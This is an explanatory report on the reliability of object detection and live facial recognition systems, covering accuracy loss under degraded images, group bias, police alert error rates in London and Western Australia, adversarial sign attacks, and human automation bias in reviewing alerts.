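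The American Automobile Association's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) found that four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years avoided 60% of night-time collisions with a dummy in ordinary clothes, up from none in the association's 2019 tests. High-visibility clothing did not reduce avoidance by day, but its effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

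Laboratory tests isolate the effect of image quality by degrading the same pictures step by step. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four real-time detectors this way (YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR), and all of them lost accuracy steadily as the damage increased. It did not test YOLO26, which *WasteBench* (2026) lists as the current version of YOLO, so the newest detectors may lose less accuracy.

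Some models can lose far more accuracy than others when image quality drops. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects the user names in text. It pixelated photographs by shrinking and re-enlarging them, then measured mean average precision, a standard accuracy score that reflects both misses and false detections. The versions of YOLO-World, a fast detector, kept only 14% to 27% of their original accuracy, while the largest versions of GLEE, a heavier model, kept 84% to 88%. The part of the model that processes the image explained most of the difference. Language helped little once the image was degraded, so an operator probably can't make up for a poor camera by describing the target more carefully.

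Vision-language models have different weak points. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on multiple-choice questions about images altered in 133 ways. On one of the two question sets, most mild changes lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point. But a light "glass blur", which makes a picture look slightly frosted, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from changing the image's resolution or bending its geometry. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, which may do better. A reviewer comparing a slightly soft picture with a very dark one would probably guess wrongly which caused more errors in the tested models.

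### Small objects and missing depth

When image quality falls, accuracy drops most for small objects because they contain few pixels. In the pixelation tests, Pathak and colleagues found that accuracy dropped much less for objects at least 96 pixels wide and high than for those of 32 pixels or less. Performance also held up well in images with one or two objects, fell once there were more than three, and levelled off at about ten. A camera high above a crowded concourse has both problems, since its images contain many small objects.

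Pixelation removed nearly the same share of accuracy regardless of how much objects overlapped. But a half-hidden person may already be harder to detect than a fully visible one, even in the sharp image.

A single camera image contains no direct measurement of distance, so software that needs distances has to infer them from clues such as an object's size and its position in the picture. On a flat road, things that appear lower in the picture are usually closer. A network can learn this relationship from cars whose cameras are all mounted at the same height, but the relationship changes if someone installs the same software in a truck, where the camera sits higher.

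When a camera rises by ΔH metres, an object z metres away appears lower in the picture by about f × ΔH ÷ z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and a car 20 metres away, raising the camera by 0.76 metres makes the car appear 38 pixels lower. The network then tends to underestimate the car's distance.

*CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a driving simulator. Raising the camera by 0.76 metres cut a detector's accuracy at placing cars in three dimensions from 76% to 41%, and its distance estimates became 0.63 metres too short on average. When the researchers supplied the true distances, accuracy at the new height returned to 76%. Their proposed remedy averages the network's own estimate with one calculated from the camera's known height above the ground, because the two err in opposite directions. It works only if someone enters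 the right height. Whether the camera has been raised or the wrong height entered, the output is a normal-looking box around a real car, with no sign that the box is in the wrong place.

### Old results on new pictures

A correct detection can also become wrong while it is still on screen. In the surveillance system of Dumitru and Spînu, five detectors work at different speeds, and the display combines the newest frame with the latest result from each. The one that recognises fights and vandalism produces a result only about every two seconds. Until the next result arrives, the word "fight" stays on a picture that may already show two people walking away. The display also doesn't indicate when the system skips frames under heavy load.

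Tracks can also break and restart when a detector briefly loses a visible object, as in the earlier suitcase example. Blur or obstruction explains some of these gaps. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, traced most of the others to the template boxes that detectors of the time used. Many newer detectors no longer use these boxes, but scores still fluctuate.

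*Albireo* (2026), a system for running detectors on small devices, bridges such gaps by keeping the boxes for recently confirmed objects on the screen for up to two missed detections. Keeping them for five or eight frames lowered accuracy because boxes remained after they had stopped matching anything.

These gaps matter most when a vehicle acts on the output. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker keeps reporting the stopped vehicle through the first nine consecutive missed detections, then drops it, and a crash follows after five more misses. At 10 frames a second, the sequence takes 1.4 seconds, but a person watching the display would see the vehicle disappear only about half a second before the crash.

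### Uneven errors across groups of people

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Britain's national measurement laboratory, NPL (2025), tested the face-matching software that police used to search about 19 million custody photographs. The software searches for suspects after an incident rather than scanning crowds live, but like live systems, it compares faces by similarity score. The government's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person's photograph was in the database.

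Its false positive rate varied widely by race and sex. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Among black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would wrongly return a match in 4 cases if everyone searched were white, and in 990 if everyone were a black woman.

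A face recognition system that applies a single threshold to everyone can produce far more false matches for some groups than for others. If photographs of different people in one group tend to get higher similarity scores, more of those pairs exceed the threshold. The person checking one match sees two faces and perhaps a score, and cannot tell from these that false match rates differ between groups.

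The software was an old version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the software's maker, Cognitec, as saying that later versions had greatly reduced the bias. The government has since bought a different algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. The results are therefore poor evidence about current products, but they show that police spent years using a system that was more accurate for some groups than others, with trained people checking its matches.

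Error rates can also differ between groups at the earlier step of finding a face, and a face that the detector misses never reaches the matching step. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether detectors miss more men or more women, but that detectors tend to put dark-skinned people at a disadvantage.

### Why ten frames are not ten witnesses

A detector can repeat the same error in consecutive frames, so ten detections of a suitcase in a row may not amount to ten independent confirmations. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a suitcase in 10% of frames and the system sends an alert after five detections in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability that any given run of five frames would trigger a false alert would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if the cause is a bench that looks like a suitcase from that angle, the bench is there in every frame. In the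 extreme case, 10% of scenes contain such an object and the detector errs in every frame of them. The chance of a false alert in a given scene is then 10%, however many frames the rule requires.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a case from real driving data in which a lidar (laser ranging) detector lost a car for three time steps and then found it again. Before the gap, the tracker put the probability that the car existed at 99.9%. If each miss is treated as independent, with a 5% chance of happening, three in a row reduce that probability to 11%. If the calculation allows for misses tending to cluster, the probability is still 87.5%. Trackers with this change performed better with all three detectors in the study.

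A fixed camera films the same bench from the same position every day, so it can repeat the same false detection whenever the lighting that triggers it returns. A camera on a moving car at least captures each object from new angles.

Combining frames can remove brief errors. Dumitru and Spînu used software to read number plates in 33 video clips. The best single frame gave the correct plate in 22 clips, and a vote across frames raised this to 27. In the other six, the software had misread the plate in almost every frame, for instance by taking a 5 for an S, so voting could not correct the error. With voting, however, the average share of wrong characters rose slightly, from 17.3% to 18.2%.

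Filters that remove flickering detections also remove errors that a reviewer might have found suspicious, and leave the steady ones. A reviewer who replays the clip then sees the same label throughout and may take this as further evidence that the label is right. A second camera at a different angle would be a much better check because it is less likely to produce the same error.

### Errors caused on purpose

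Neural networks add up many small influences from across an image. An attacker can calculate a pattern that makes many of these influences push the result the same way, so a change that looks harmless to a person alters the classification. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. Such a pattern, printed on a sticker or poster, can stop a detector from finding a real traffic sign or make it report one that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed early on that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial system on the road.

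Most later attacks were tested on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested three published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial cars from 2023 and 2024. The researchers calculated the patterns on two public detectors, without access to the cars' own software. Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car they tested, only two had any effect. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks were transferred between models.

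Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to work only once. If there are n independent chances and the attack succeeds in each with probability p, then:

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

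chance of planting a fake one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time succeeds overall in only 35% of cases. A fake sign that works just 10% of the time succeeds in 65%. (Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real difference is probably smaller.)

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that was deceived had it. The tests also have limits. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public, drove at 5 miles per hour in sunshine, and did not try fake signs on the cars. Their results suggest that a pattern made for one model often fails on another, but an attacker with a car's actual software would not have that problem.

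Other attacks try to overload the system instead of changing one label. An image that produces a very large number of candidate boxes creates more work for later steps, and the system falls behind and skips frames. Non-maximum suppression is especially vulnerable because it compares boxes with one another, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. YOLO26 is less vulnerable because by default it omits that step and caps the number of boxes. Attackers can also overload the reviewer, since a few extra false alerts can make an already long queue much longer.

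### What defences cost

Training on damaged images is the most direct defence. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trained vision-language models to recover information from corrupted internal representations of images. Under heavy noise, a standard model's score on one set of questions fell from 61.9 to 57.4, while the specially trained model's score fell from 63.5 to 60.4. The gain is modest, but the training did not reduce performance on clean images.

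Larger models are another option for detectors. In tests by Pathak and colleagues, larger models tended to resist pixelation better (a correlation of 0.68), but they generally need more computing per frame, so an operator who switches to one may have to buy more hardware or analyse fewer frames. Saxena and colleagues found no such simple relationship with size among vision-language models.

A model can also adjust itself to the images it receives while in use. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) improved detectors this way on many kinds of damaged images, including some where YOLO-World's accuracy had fallen almost to zero. Some competing methods did worse than no adjustment at all. Adjustment also takes extra computing time, and the model in use is no longer quite the one tested before installation.

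For unfamiliar objects, developers can add an "unknown" label. When Zhang and colleagues first did so, their detector gave most unfamiliar objects the new label, but only 0.5% of them remained in the output because it kept only 100 boxes per image and ranked patches of background higher. Ranking boxes by how well they seemed to fit an object raised this to 43.5% and lowered accuracy on known classes by about one point. The rest of the unfamiliar objects were still missing or mislabelled. Like the other ways of flagging uncertainty discussed later, an "unknown" label also gives the reviewer more to check. On a busy platform, a detector that marks every pushchair, cello case and folded wheelchair as "unknown" could easily send more alerts than one person can open.

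## How often are live facial recognition alerts wrong?

Police forces usually report live facial recognition errors as a share of all faces scanned. An officer who receives an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which can be thousands of times larger.

Police in Western Australia ran a trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with cameras on or near a marked van at 43 locations. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. The force divides the incorrect alerts by the number of faces to get an error rate of 0.00065%, which means a passer-by had about a 1 in 153,000 chance of setting off a false alert. But 3.1% of the alerts were incorrect, so an officer looking at an alert had about a 1 in 32 chance of looking at the wrong person.

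### From faces to alerts

Three quantities determine how many alerts are correct:

- π, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist
- *h*, the hit rate, which is the share of those people for whom the system raises an alert
- *f*, the false-alert rate, which is the share of everyone else for whom it raises one

If *N* people walk past, the expected numbers are:

correct alerts = *N* × π × *h*

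false alerts = *N* × (1 − π) × *f*

In the formula for precision, *N* cancels out:

precision = π*h* ÷ [π*h* + (1 − π)*f*]

Suppose π is the share of the crowd on the watchlist, *h* is the chance that the system flags someone who is on it, and *f* is the chance that it flags someone who isn't. Almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist, so 1 − π is very close to 1, and the share of alerts that are wrong is roughly *f* ÷ (π*h* + *f*). Even when *f* is tiny, most alerts will be wrong if π*h* is smaller still.

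Here is an invented example with a million faces, a hit rate of 80% and one false alert per 250,000 faces:

| Share of passers-by on the watchlist | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 4 | 83% |
| Nobody | 0 | 4 | 100% |

Only the crowd and the watchlist differ between the rows.

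Something similar probably happened within the Australian trial. At the Perth Royal Show, a large agricultural fair, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or one per 14,900 faces, against one per 4,200 elsewhere in the trial. The force doesn't say how many of the 15 were wrong. If the number of false alerts per face scanned matched the trial average, one or two were. That would be about 10% of the alerts at the show, compared with under 3% elsewhere.

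### London's streets and its stations

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition more than any other force discussed here. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, or 0.0003%. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives a total of 2,077 alerts for that period, so about one alert in 200 was wrong.

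In mid-November 2026, the Metropolitan Police still listed the 2025 annual report as its latest, but the force also publishes a table of individual deployments. The rows for January to August in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026) add up to about 2,370 alerts, 13 confirmed false alerts and 4.0 million faces. A few rows contain errors, such as alerts that don't add up to the total, but they are too small to affect the totals much. The error rate has hardly changed since the 2025 report, whether measured per alert or per face.

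The British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at some of London's busiest railway stations. By June 2026 the force had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement from the British privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch. By the end of September it had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that there was still only one false match and that no arrest had come directly from the technology.

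Essex Police, a force east of London, had one wrong alert out of 61 in its first 38 deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). The force's software came from different suppliers.

| Force and period | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
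| Met, January to August 2026 | About 4.0 million | About 2,370 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The Met and the railway police had almost the same false-alert rate per face, yet nearly all of the Met's alerts were correct and the railway's only alert was wrong. Chance can't explain the difference, because at the Met's rate of about one alert per 1,400 faces, the railway's 330,000 faces would have produced about 230 alerts. The railway watchlist may have been short or held few people who use those stations. The system may also have missed wanted people who did walk past. The published counts can't separate these explanations, because π and *h* affect the number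 of correct alerts only through their product.

The share of alerts that were wrong was about six times as high in Western Australia as in London, because Western Australia had roughly twice as many false alerts per face and roughly a third as many total alerts per face.

The false-alert rates are all imprecise because they are based on so few errors. One error in 330,000 faces is statistically compatible with a true rate between 1 in 13 million and 1 in 59,000. The difference between Perth and London could be due to chance, since there are only nine and ten errors to compare. The number of faces is also uncertain, because the Met calls its count an estimate and someone who walks past twice may well be counted twice.

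### Thresholds and the length of the watchlist

The false-alert rate also depends on the length of the watchlist. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability *q*, and the list has *M* entries, then:

*f* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*M* ≈ *q* × *M*

The approximation holds when *q* × *M* is small, and it treats the comparisons as independent.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by the Met and South Wales Police in its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). At a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers whose pictures were on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Both rates correspond to about one false match per 60 million comparisons. At a threshold of 0.64, the system raised no false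 alerts in the test.

The Met set the threshold at 0.64 for every deployment in its 2026 record, with watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. If NPL's rate for 0.60 had carried over to the street, a list of 17,700 would have produced a false alert for 1 in 3,400 people, or about 1,200 false alerts from January to August. The force recorded 13. The comparison is rough because test conditions differ from those on the street, but it suggests that raising the threshold by 0.04 can make an unusable system usable. Raising it also lowers the hit rate.

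The Western Australian Police Force calls its threshold "conservative" but doesn't give the number. Its watchlist had 8,000 people according to AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people*, or about 4,000 according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. Either list is much shorter than the Met's and should have led to fewer false alerts per face, but the Western Australian force had more. A lower threshold, worse camera positions or chance might explain the difference. The two forces' software may be much the same, since Biometric Update infers that Western Australia's supplier was NEC, the Japanese company whose live system NPL tested.

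Official targets can be far looser than actual performance. The British Home Office tested live facial recognition at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, with a threshold of 0.64 and a target false-alert rate of 0.1%. A force that scanned three million faces at that rate would get 3,000 false alerts, more than all of the Met's alerts in a year. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the Holyhead system scanned about 7,500 faces with no incorrect alerts. Since the target would have allowed seven or eight, this is good evidence that the system met it. But the result shows almost nothing about whether the system was as accurate as the Met's, because at the Met's rate only about one trial of this size in 40 would produce a false alert.

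### Eight out of ten

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force said the figure came from a very small sample and the imbalances were not statistically significant, but that it would keep them under review.

Ten cases are few, but whether they are too few depends on who walked past the cameras. Suppose everyone had the same chance of setting off a false alert. The probability that eight or more out of ten would involve Black people then depends on the share of passers-by who were Black:

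| Black share of passers-by | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% |
| 30% | 0.16% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

At the usual 5% significance level, the result is consistent with chance only if about half of the people scanned were Black. That may be true of some deployments, but Black people make up about 14% of London's population. The small sample makes the size of any imbalance very uncertain, but it doesn't by itself mean the imbalance is likely due to chance.

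A real imbalance could have a cause other than the software. A false alert occurs only if someone resembles a person on the watchlist, so if the list contains many young Black men, a young Black man in the crowd could be mistaken for more people, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The Met attributes demographic imbalances in its alerts overall to deploying the technology in crime hotspots. The South East Londoner objects that arrests from the technology do not match the distribution of offences across London.

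NPL designed its tests to find differences by race, age and sex. It found no statistically significant racial difference in false alerts at thresholds of 0.60 and above, but at lower thresholds Black people were more likely to trigger one. The Met relies on this result, which is a reason to keep the threshold high. But the test produced no false alerts at 0.64, the threshold the Met uses, so it can't be used to compare groups at that setting. The Met's own errors are better evidence, and there are now more of them, but the 2026 deployment record doesn't give the ethnicity of the 13 people involved. Publishing it would more than double the sample.

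### Why forces seldom report misses

Counting misses requires knowing which people on the watchlist walked past without an alert, and nobody knows that in an ordinary crowd. Privacy rules also prevent a later check. In Western Australia, the system pixelated every face that didn't match and deleted the data immediately, and the Met deletes such data too. To search the faces again for missed suspects, a force would have to store images of hundreds of thousands of people it has no reason to suspect.

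The figures the force published for the Australian trial don't show how many people on the list the system missed. The trial produced 283 correct alerts. The system would have missed about 35 people if its hit rate was 89%, as in NPL's test at a threshold of 0.60, and 283 if it was 50%.

NPL could measure the hit rate because it knew when its volunteers passed the camera. Hit rates on the street may well be lower, since wanted people may look down or wear hoods, and police may have only an old photograph of them. Small details of the site also affect how well the camera sees faces. In Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials*, researchers who observed early British trials describe a flag seller who set up so near a camera that an Italian flag sometimes blocked its view. Officers considered asking the seller to move but decided against it because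 people looked up at the flag, which gave the camera a better picture of their faces. The researchers concluded that "assisted" facial recognition would be a better name than "automated".

A police force could repeat NPL's method cheaply by adding photographs of a few dozen officers to the watchlist and having those officers walk past its cameras in plain clothes. Without a test like this, a low number of false alerts does not show how many of the people on the watchlist who pass the cameras are detected.

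### The seconds after an alert

When a score exceeds the threshold, officers see the face from the camera beside the photograph from the watchlist. The person is still walking, and at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second they cover 14 metres in ten seconds, which may take them round a corner or down the steps of a station. In that time an officer has to compare the two photographs, find the right person in the crowd and decide whether to approach.

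The Western Australian Police Force says that when reviewing an alert, its officers consider how similar the images are, the similarity score, and environmental and technical factors. If they think it appropriate, they then speak to the person and check who it is. An alert alone gives them no power to arrest anyone. The conversation is a much better check than the image review because an officer can ask for a name and documents, but it also means that police stop some people the system has wrongly flagged.

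The most detailed account of how officers handle alerts comes from the Met's early trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of them in 2018 and 2019 and published an independent report in July 2019. They analysed 42 alerts:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible and did nothing | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
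| Officers stopped the person and found that the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and found that the match was right | 8 |

Only 8 of the 42 alerts, or 19%, were verified matches. Nobody checked the 16 alerts that officers rejected. If all 16 were wrong, officers caught just over half of the known errors by looking and the rest only by stopping someone. The Met disputed the report and preferred to count errors as a share of all faces scanned, which gave a rate of about 0.1%. The disagreement over which denominator to use therefore dates back to the trials. The 19% figure is now out of date, since the Met counts about 99.5% of its current alerts as correct.

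Officers' record of catching false alerts before a stop has changed much less. The Met's system wrongly flagged ten people in 2024–25. Officers spoke to six of them, each for under five minutes, so at least six of the errors got past the on-screen check. They did not stop the other four, but the force doesn't say whether officers rejected all four alerts or failed to reach some of the people. In a separate pilot in Croydon, the cameras wrongly flagged one person out of more than 470,000 who walked past. Officers spoke to that person too before letting them go, according to Q Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*.

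Police in Western Australia reported nine errors but did not break down the total. Officers may have dismissed some of those alerts on the screen and discovered others by talking to the person. The force describes both checks and says it reviews incorrect alerts after each deployment, so it presumably has the breakdown. Those figures would show how many of the errors led officers to approach someone, and whether the on-screen check caught any of them.

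A mistaken alert can lead to a long stop. In February 2024, Met officers near London Bridge station stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer with a group that tries to steer young people away from knife crime, after the system wrongly matched him with someone on the watchlist. By his account, they held him for 20 to 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them identity documents. Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch took the Met to court, and the High Court ruled for the force in 2026.

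His stop predates the annual report's figures, and one case can't show how often such stops happen. But high precision could plausibly lead to a stop like his. With ten false alerts in 203 deployments, an officer would have to attend about 20 deployments, on average, to be present for one. An officer used to correct alerts may think that a man who denies being the wanted person is lying. Psychologists have run experiments on the separate question of how well people compare two unfamiliar faces.

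### How the police and their critics read the figures

The Met emphasises that nobody was arrested because of a false alert and that the technology led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. After the court ruling, its commissioner called live facial recognition one of policing's biggest breakthroughs. *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives a figure of 12 false alerts for "last year", which differs from the annual report's figure, probably because it covers a slightly different period.

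Critics mostly accept the counts but dispute their significance. Big Brother Watch (2025) points out that most of the people the system flagged that year were not wanted for arrest. This is consistent with the Met's totals of 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, or 46%. In the first eight months of 2026, the ratio of arrests to alerts was about 52%.

An alert counts as correct if it identifies the right person, whether or not the police then take any action. The Met's watchlist includes people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders whose conditions officers want to check, and many of those checks find nothing wrong. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026, all 15 alerts were correct, but 12 led to no action. In Western Australia, officers identified 146 registered sex offenders and made 122 arrests. Those groups can overlap, as the 33 alerts in the trial's first week produced 44 recorded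 outcomes: 19 arrests, 21 identified sex offenders, two welfare checks and two errors. People who value regular checks on sex offenders will count even checks that find nothing wrong as successes, unlike people who care mainly about catching fugitives.

Another objection is that police forces count their own errors. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, argues in *WA Police facial recognition* that error rates remain uncertain because the police do not publish audited data from live trials. Its charge of secrecy is too strong for London, where the threshold, watchlist size and number of alerts for each deployment are public. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, used a London Assembly member's years of personal tracking to offer an alternative to the Met's own report. But Electronic Frontiers Australia is right about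 audits, because the force whose officers act on an alert also decides whether to count it as correct.

Besides confirmed alerts, the Met's record lists "true alerts unconfirmed", which presumably means that officers believed the match but never established the person's identity. There were about 37 of these from January to August 2026, nearly three times the number of confirmed false alerts. The column for unconfirmed false alerts is zero throughout. If all 37 matches were wrong, the share of wrong alerts would be 2.1% instead of 0.5%. Most were probably right, since nearly all the confirmed alerts were, and even 2.1% would be a low error rate. An outside auditor could narrow the range by comparing the paired photographs, if the force still has them.

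Western Australia's police are now evaluating their trial internally, including the system's performance and its effect on the community. They could settle the question about the nine errors by publishing, for each one, whether an officer approached the person before anyone noticed the mistake.

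## How well do people judge what the machine has flagged?

People easily recognise faces they know, but they are much worse at comparing the faces of strangers. A reviewer who gets a facial recognition alert nearly always has to compare strangers, often in photographs taken years apart. This skill is easy to test because experimenters know for certain whether two pictures show the same person.

### Passport officers and live applicants

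White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office, who compare faces for a living. The officers sat at their desks while 34 students went from one to the next with numbered cards. When an officer typed in a student's number, a laptop showed a photograph for up to ten seconds, either of the student or of someone who looked similar. The students couldn't see the screen, so their behaviour couldn't reveal whether the photograph was theirs. Officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones.

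The task was easier than much real passport work. The students' photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had just 17 people of each sex to pick a lookalike from. A real impostor can look for a document whose owner resembles them, or change their own appearance to match the photograph.

In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared 84 pairs of photographs with no time limit. Participants correctly judged 70.9% of the pairs that showed the same person and 89.4% of those that showed different people. The officers took much longer than the students but were more accurate in only one of the four conditions, and only slightly. On a standard test of 40 pairs, officers scored 79.2% and the general population 81.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

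Length of service made no difference in any of the three tests, although some officers had done the job for over 20 years. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they rarely find out whether they were right. Nearly all had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature, but it had no visible benefit. Scores varied far more between individuals than between groups. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%.

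### Choosing from the software's list

Comparing faces is harder when software has selected the most similar ones. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated a check that the Australian passport office used to catch people applying under a second name. The software compared an applicant's photograph with more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar. The researchers placed an earlier photograph of the applicant in half of these lists. Participants had 18 seconds to say whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which one.

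| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Anyone who answered "not here" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the first two groups, but would never have caught a fraudster. The comparison gives an idea of how often participants picked the wrong person. The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day in their normal work.

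Part of the difficulty was that the two photographs of each adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain why participants also did badly on lists that did not include the applicant. The researchers blame the size of the database. A search of a million faces finds strangers who look more alike than any a psychologist could find among a few dozen students. Today's software is better at putting the right person on the list, but its wrong candidates are probably at least as convincing.

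The examiners missed the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they picked the wrong person less often, which matters more in policing. The study had only seven examiners, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

### When the software gives its answer first

A reviewer given a candidate list has to decide whether anyone on it matches, whereas a live alert already presents two faces as a match. This can lead to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) describes two kinds of error that result. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong output, such as by stopping someone the system has misidentified, and an omission error when they overlook something because the system did not flag it.

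Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. It also found that practice alone did not cure complacency, in which people check an automated system too little because other tasks compete for their attention. They argue that attention is central to both problems.

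Experiments with pairs of faces mainly measure commission errors. Omission errors are harder to study in live facial recognition because the screen shows officers only the faces the software has flagged.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how much a wrong answer sways people's judgment. The researchers gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and no time limit. The control group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which some were told came from a computer and the rest were told came from a human. Each pair had the right label in half of these booklets and the wrong one in the other half, so the labels gave no useful information. The researchers left out 33 volunteers who misjudged two easy pairs of celebrities.

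Labels from the computer and labels from the human had almost the same effect, although volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. To find out whether the labels had changed the volunteers' sensitivity or their criterion, the researchers used two formulas from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

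Here the hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that volunteers judged to be the same person, and the false-alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs that they judged to be the same person. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, *d*′, is sensitivity, which is 0 for someone who can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. The second, *c*, is the criterion, which is positive for someone who needs a lot of evidence before saying "same" and negative for someone who says it readily.

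| Label | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in *d*′ are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in *c* between the two labels is too large for that. Volunteers could still see differences between the faces as well as before, but the label changed how similar the faces had to look for them to call the pair a match. An earlier study, Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), found a similar bias and suggested that labels drew attention away from the faces. The stable *d*′ counts against that explanation, at least for people judging one pair at a time with no time limit. Someone who is also answering a radio may well look less carefully.

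The effect was modest. Labelling two strangers as the same person, rather than as different people, changed about 8 decisions in 100, and volunteers still rejected three quarters of the false matches. But they had no experience of the "computer" being right, whereas an officer whose last hundred alerts were all correct has much better reason to trust the next one.

Bias also seems to grow when faces are harder to judge. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that volunteers shifted their judgements further towards the algorithm's decision when the faces were masked.

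### What a readiness to confirm costs

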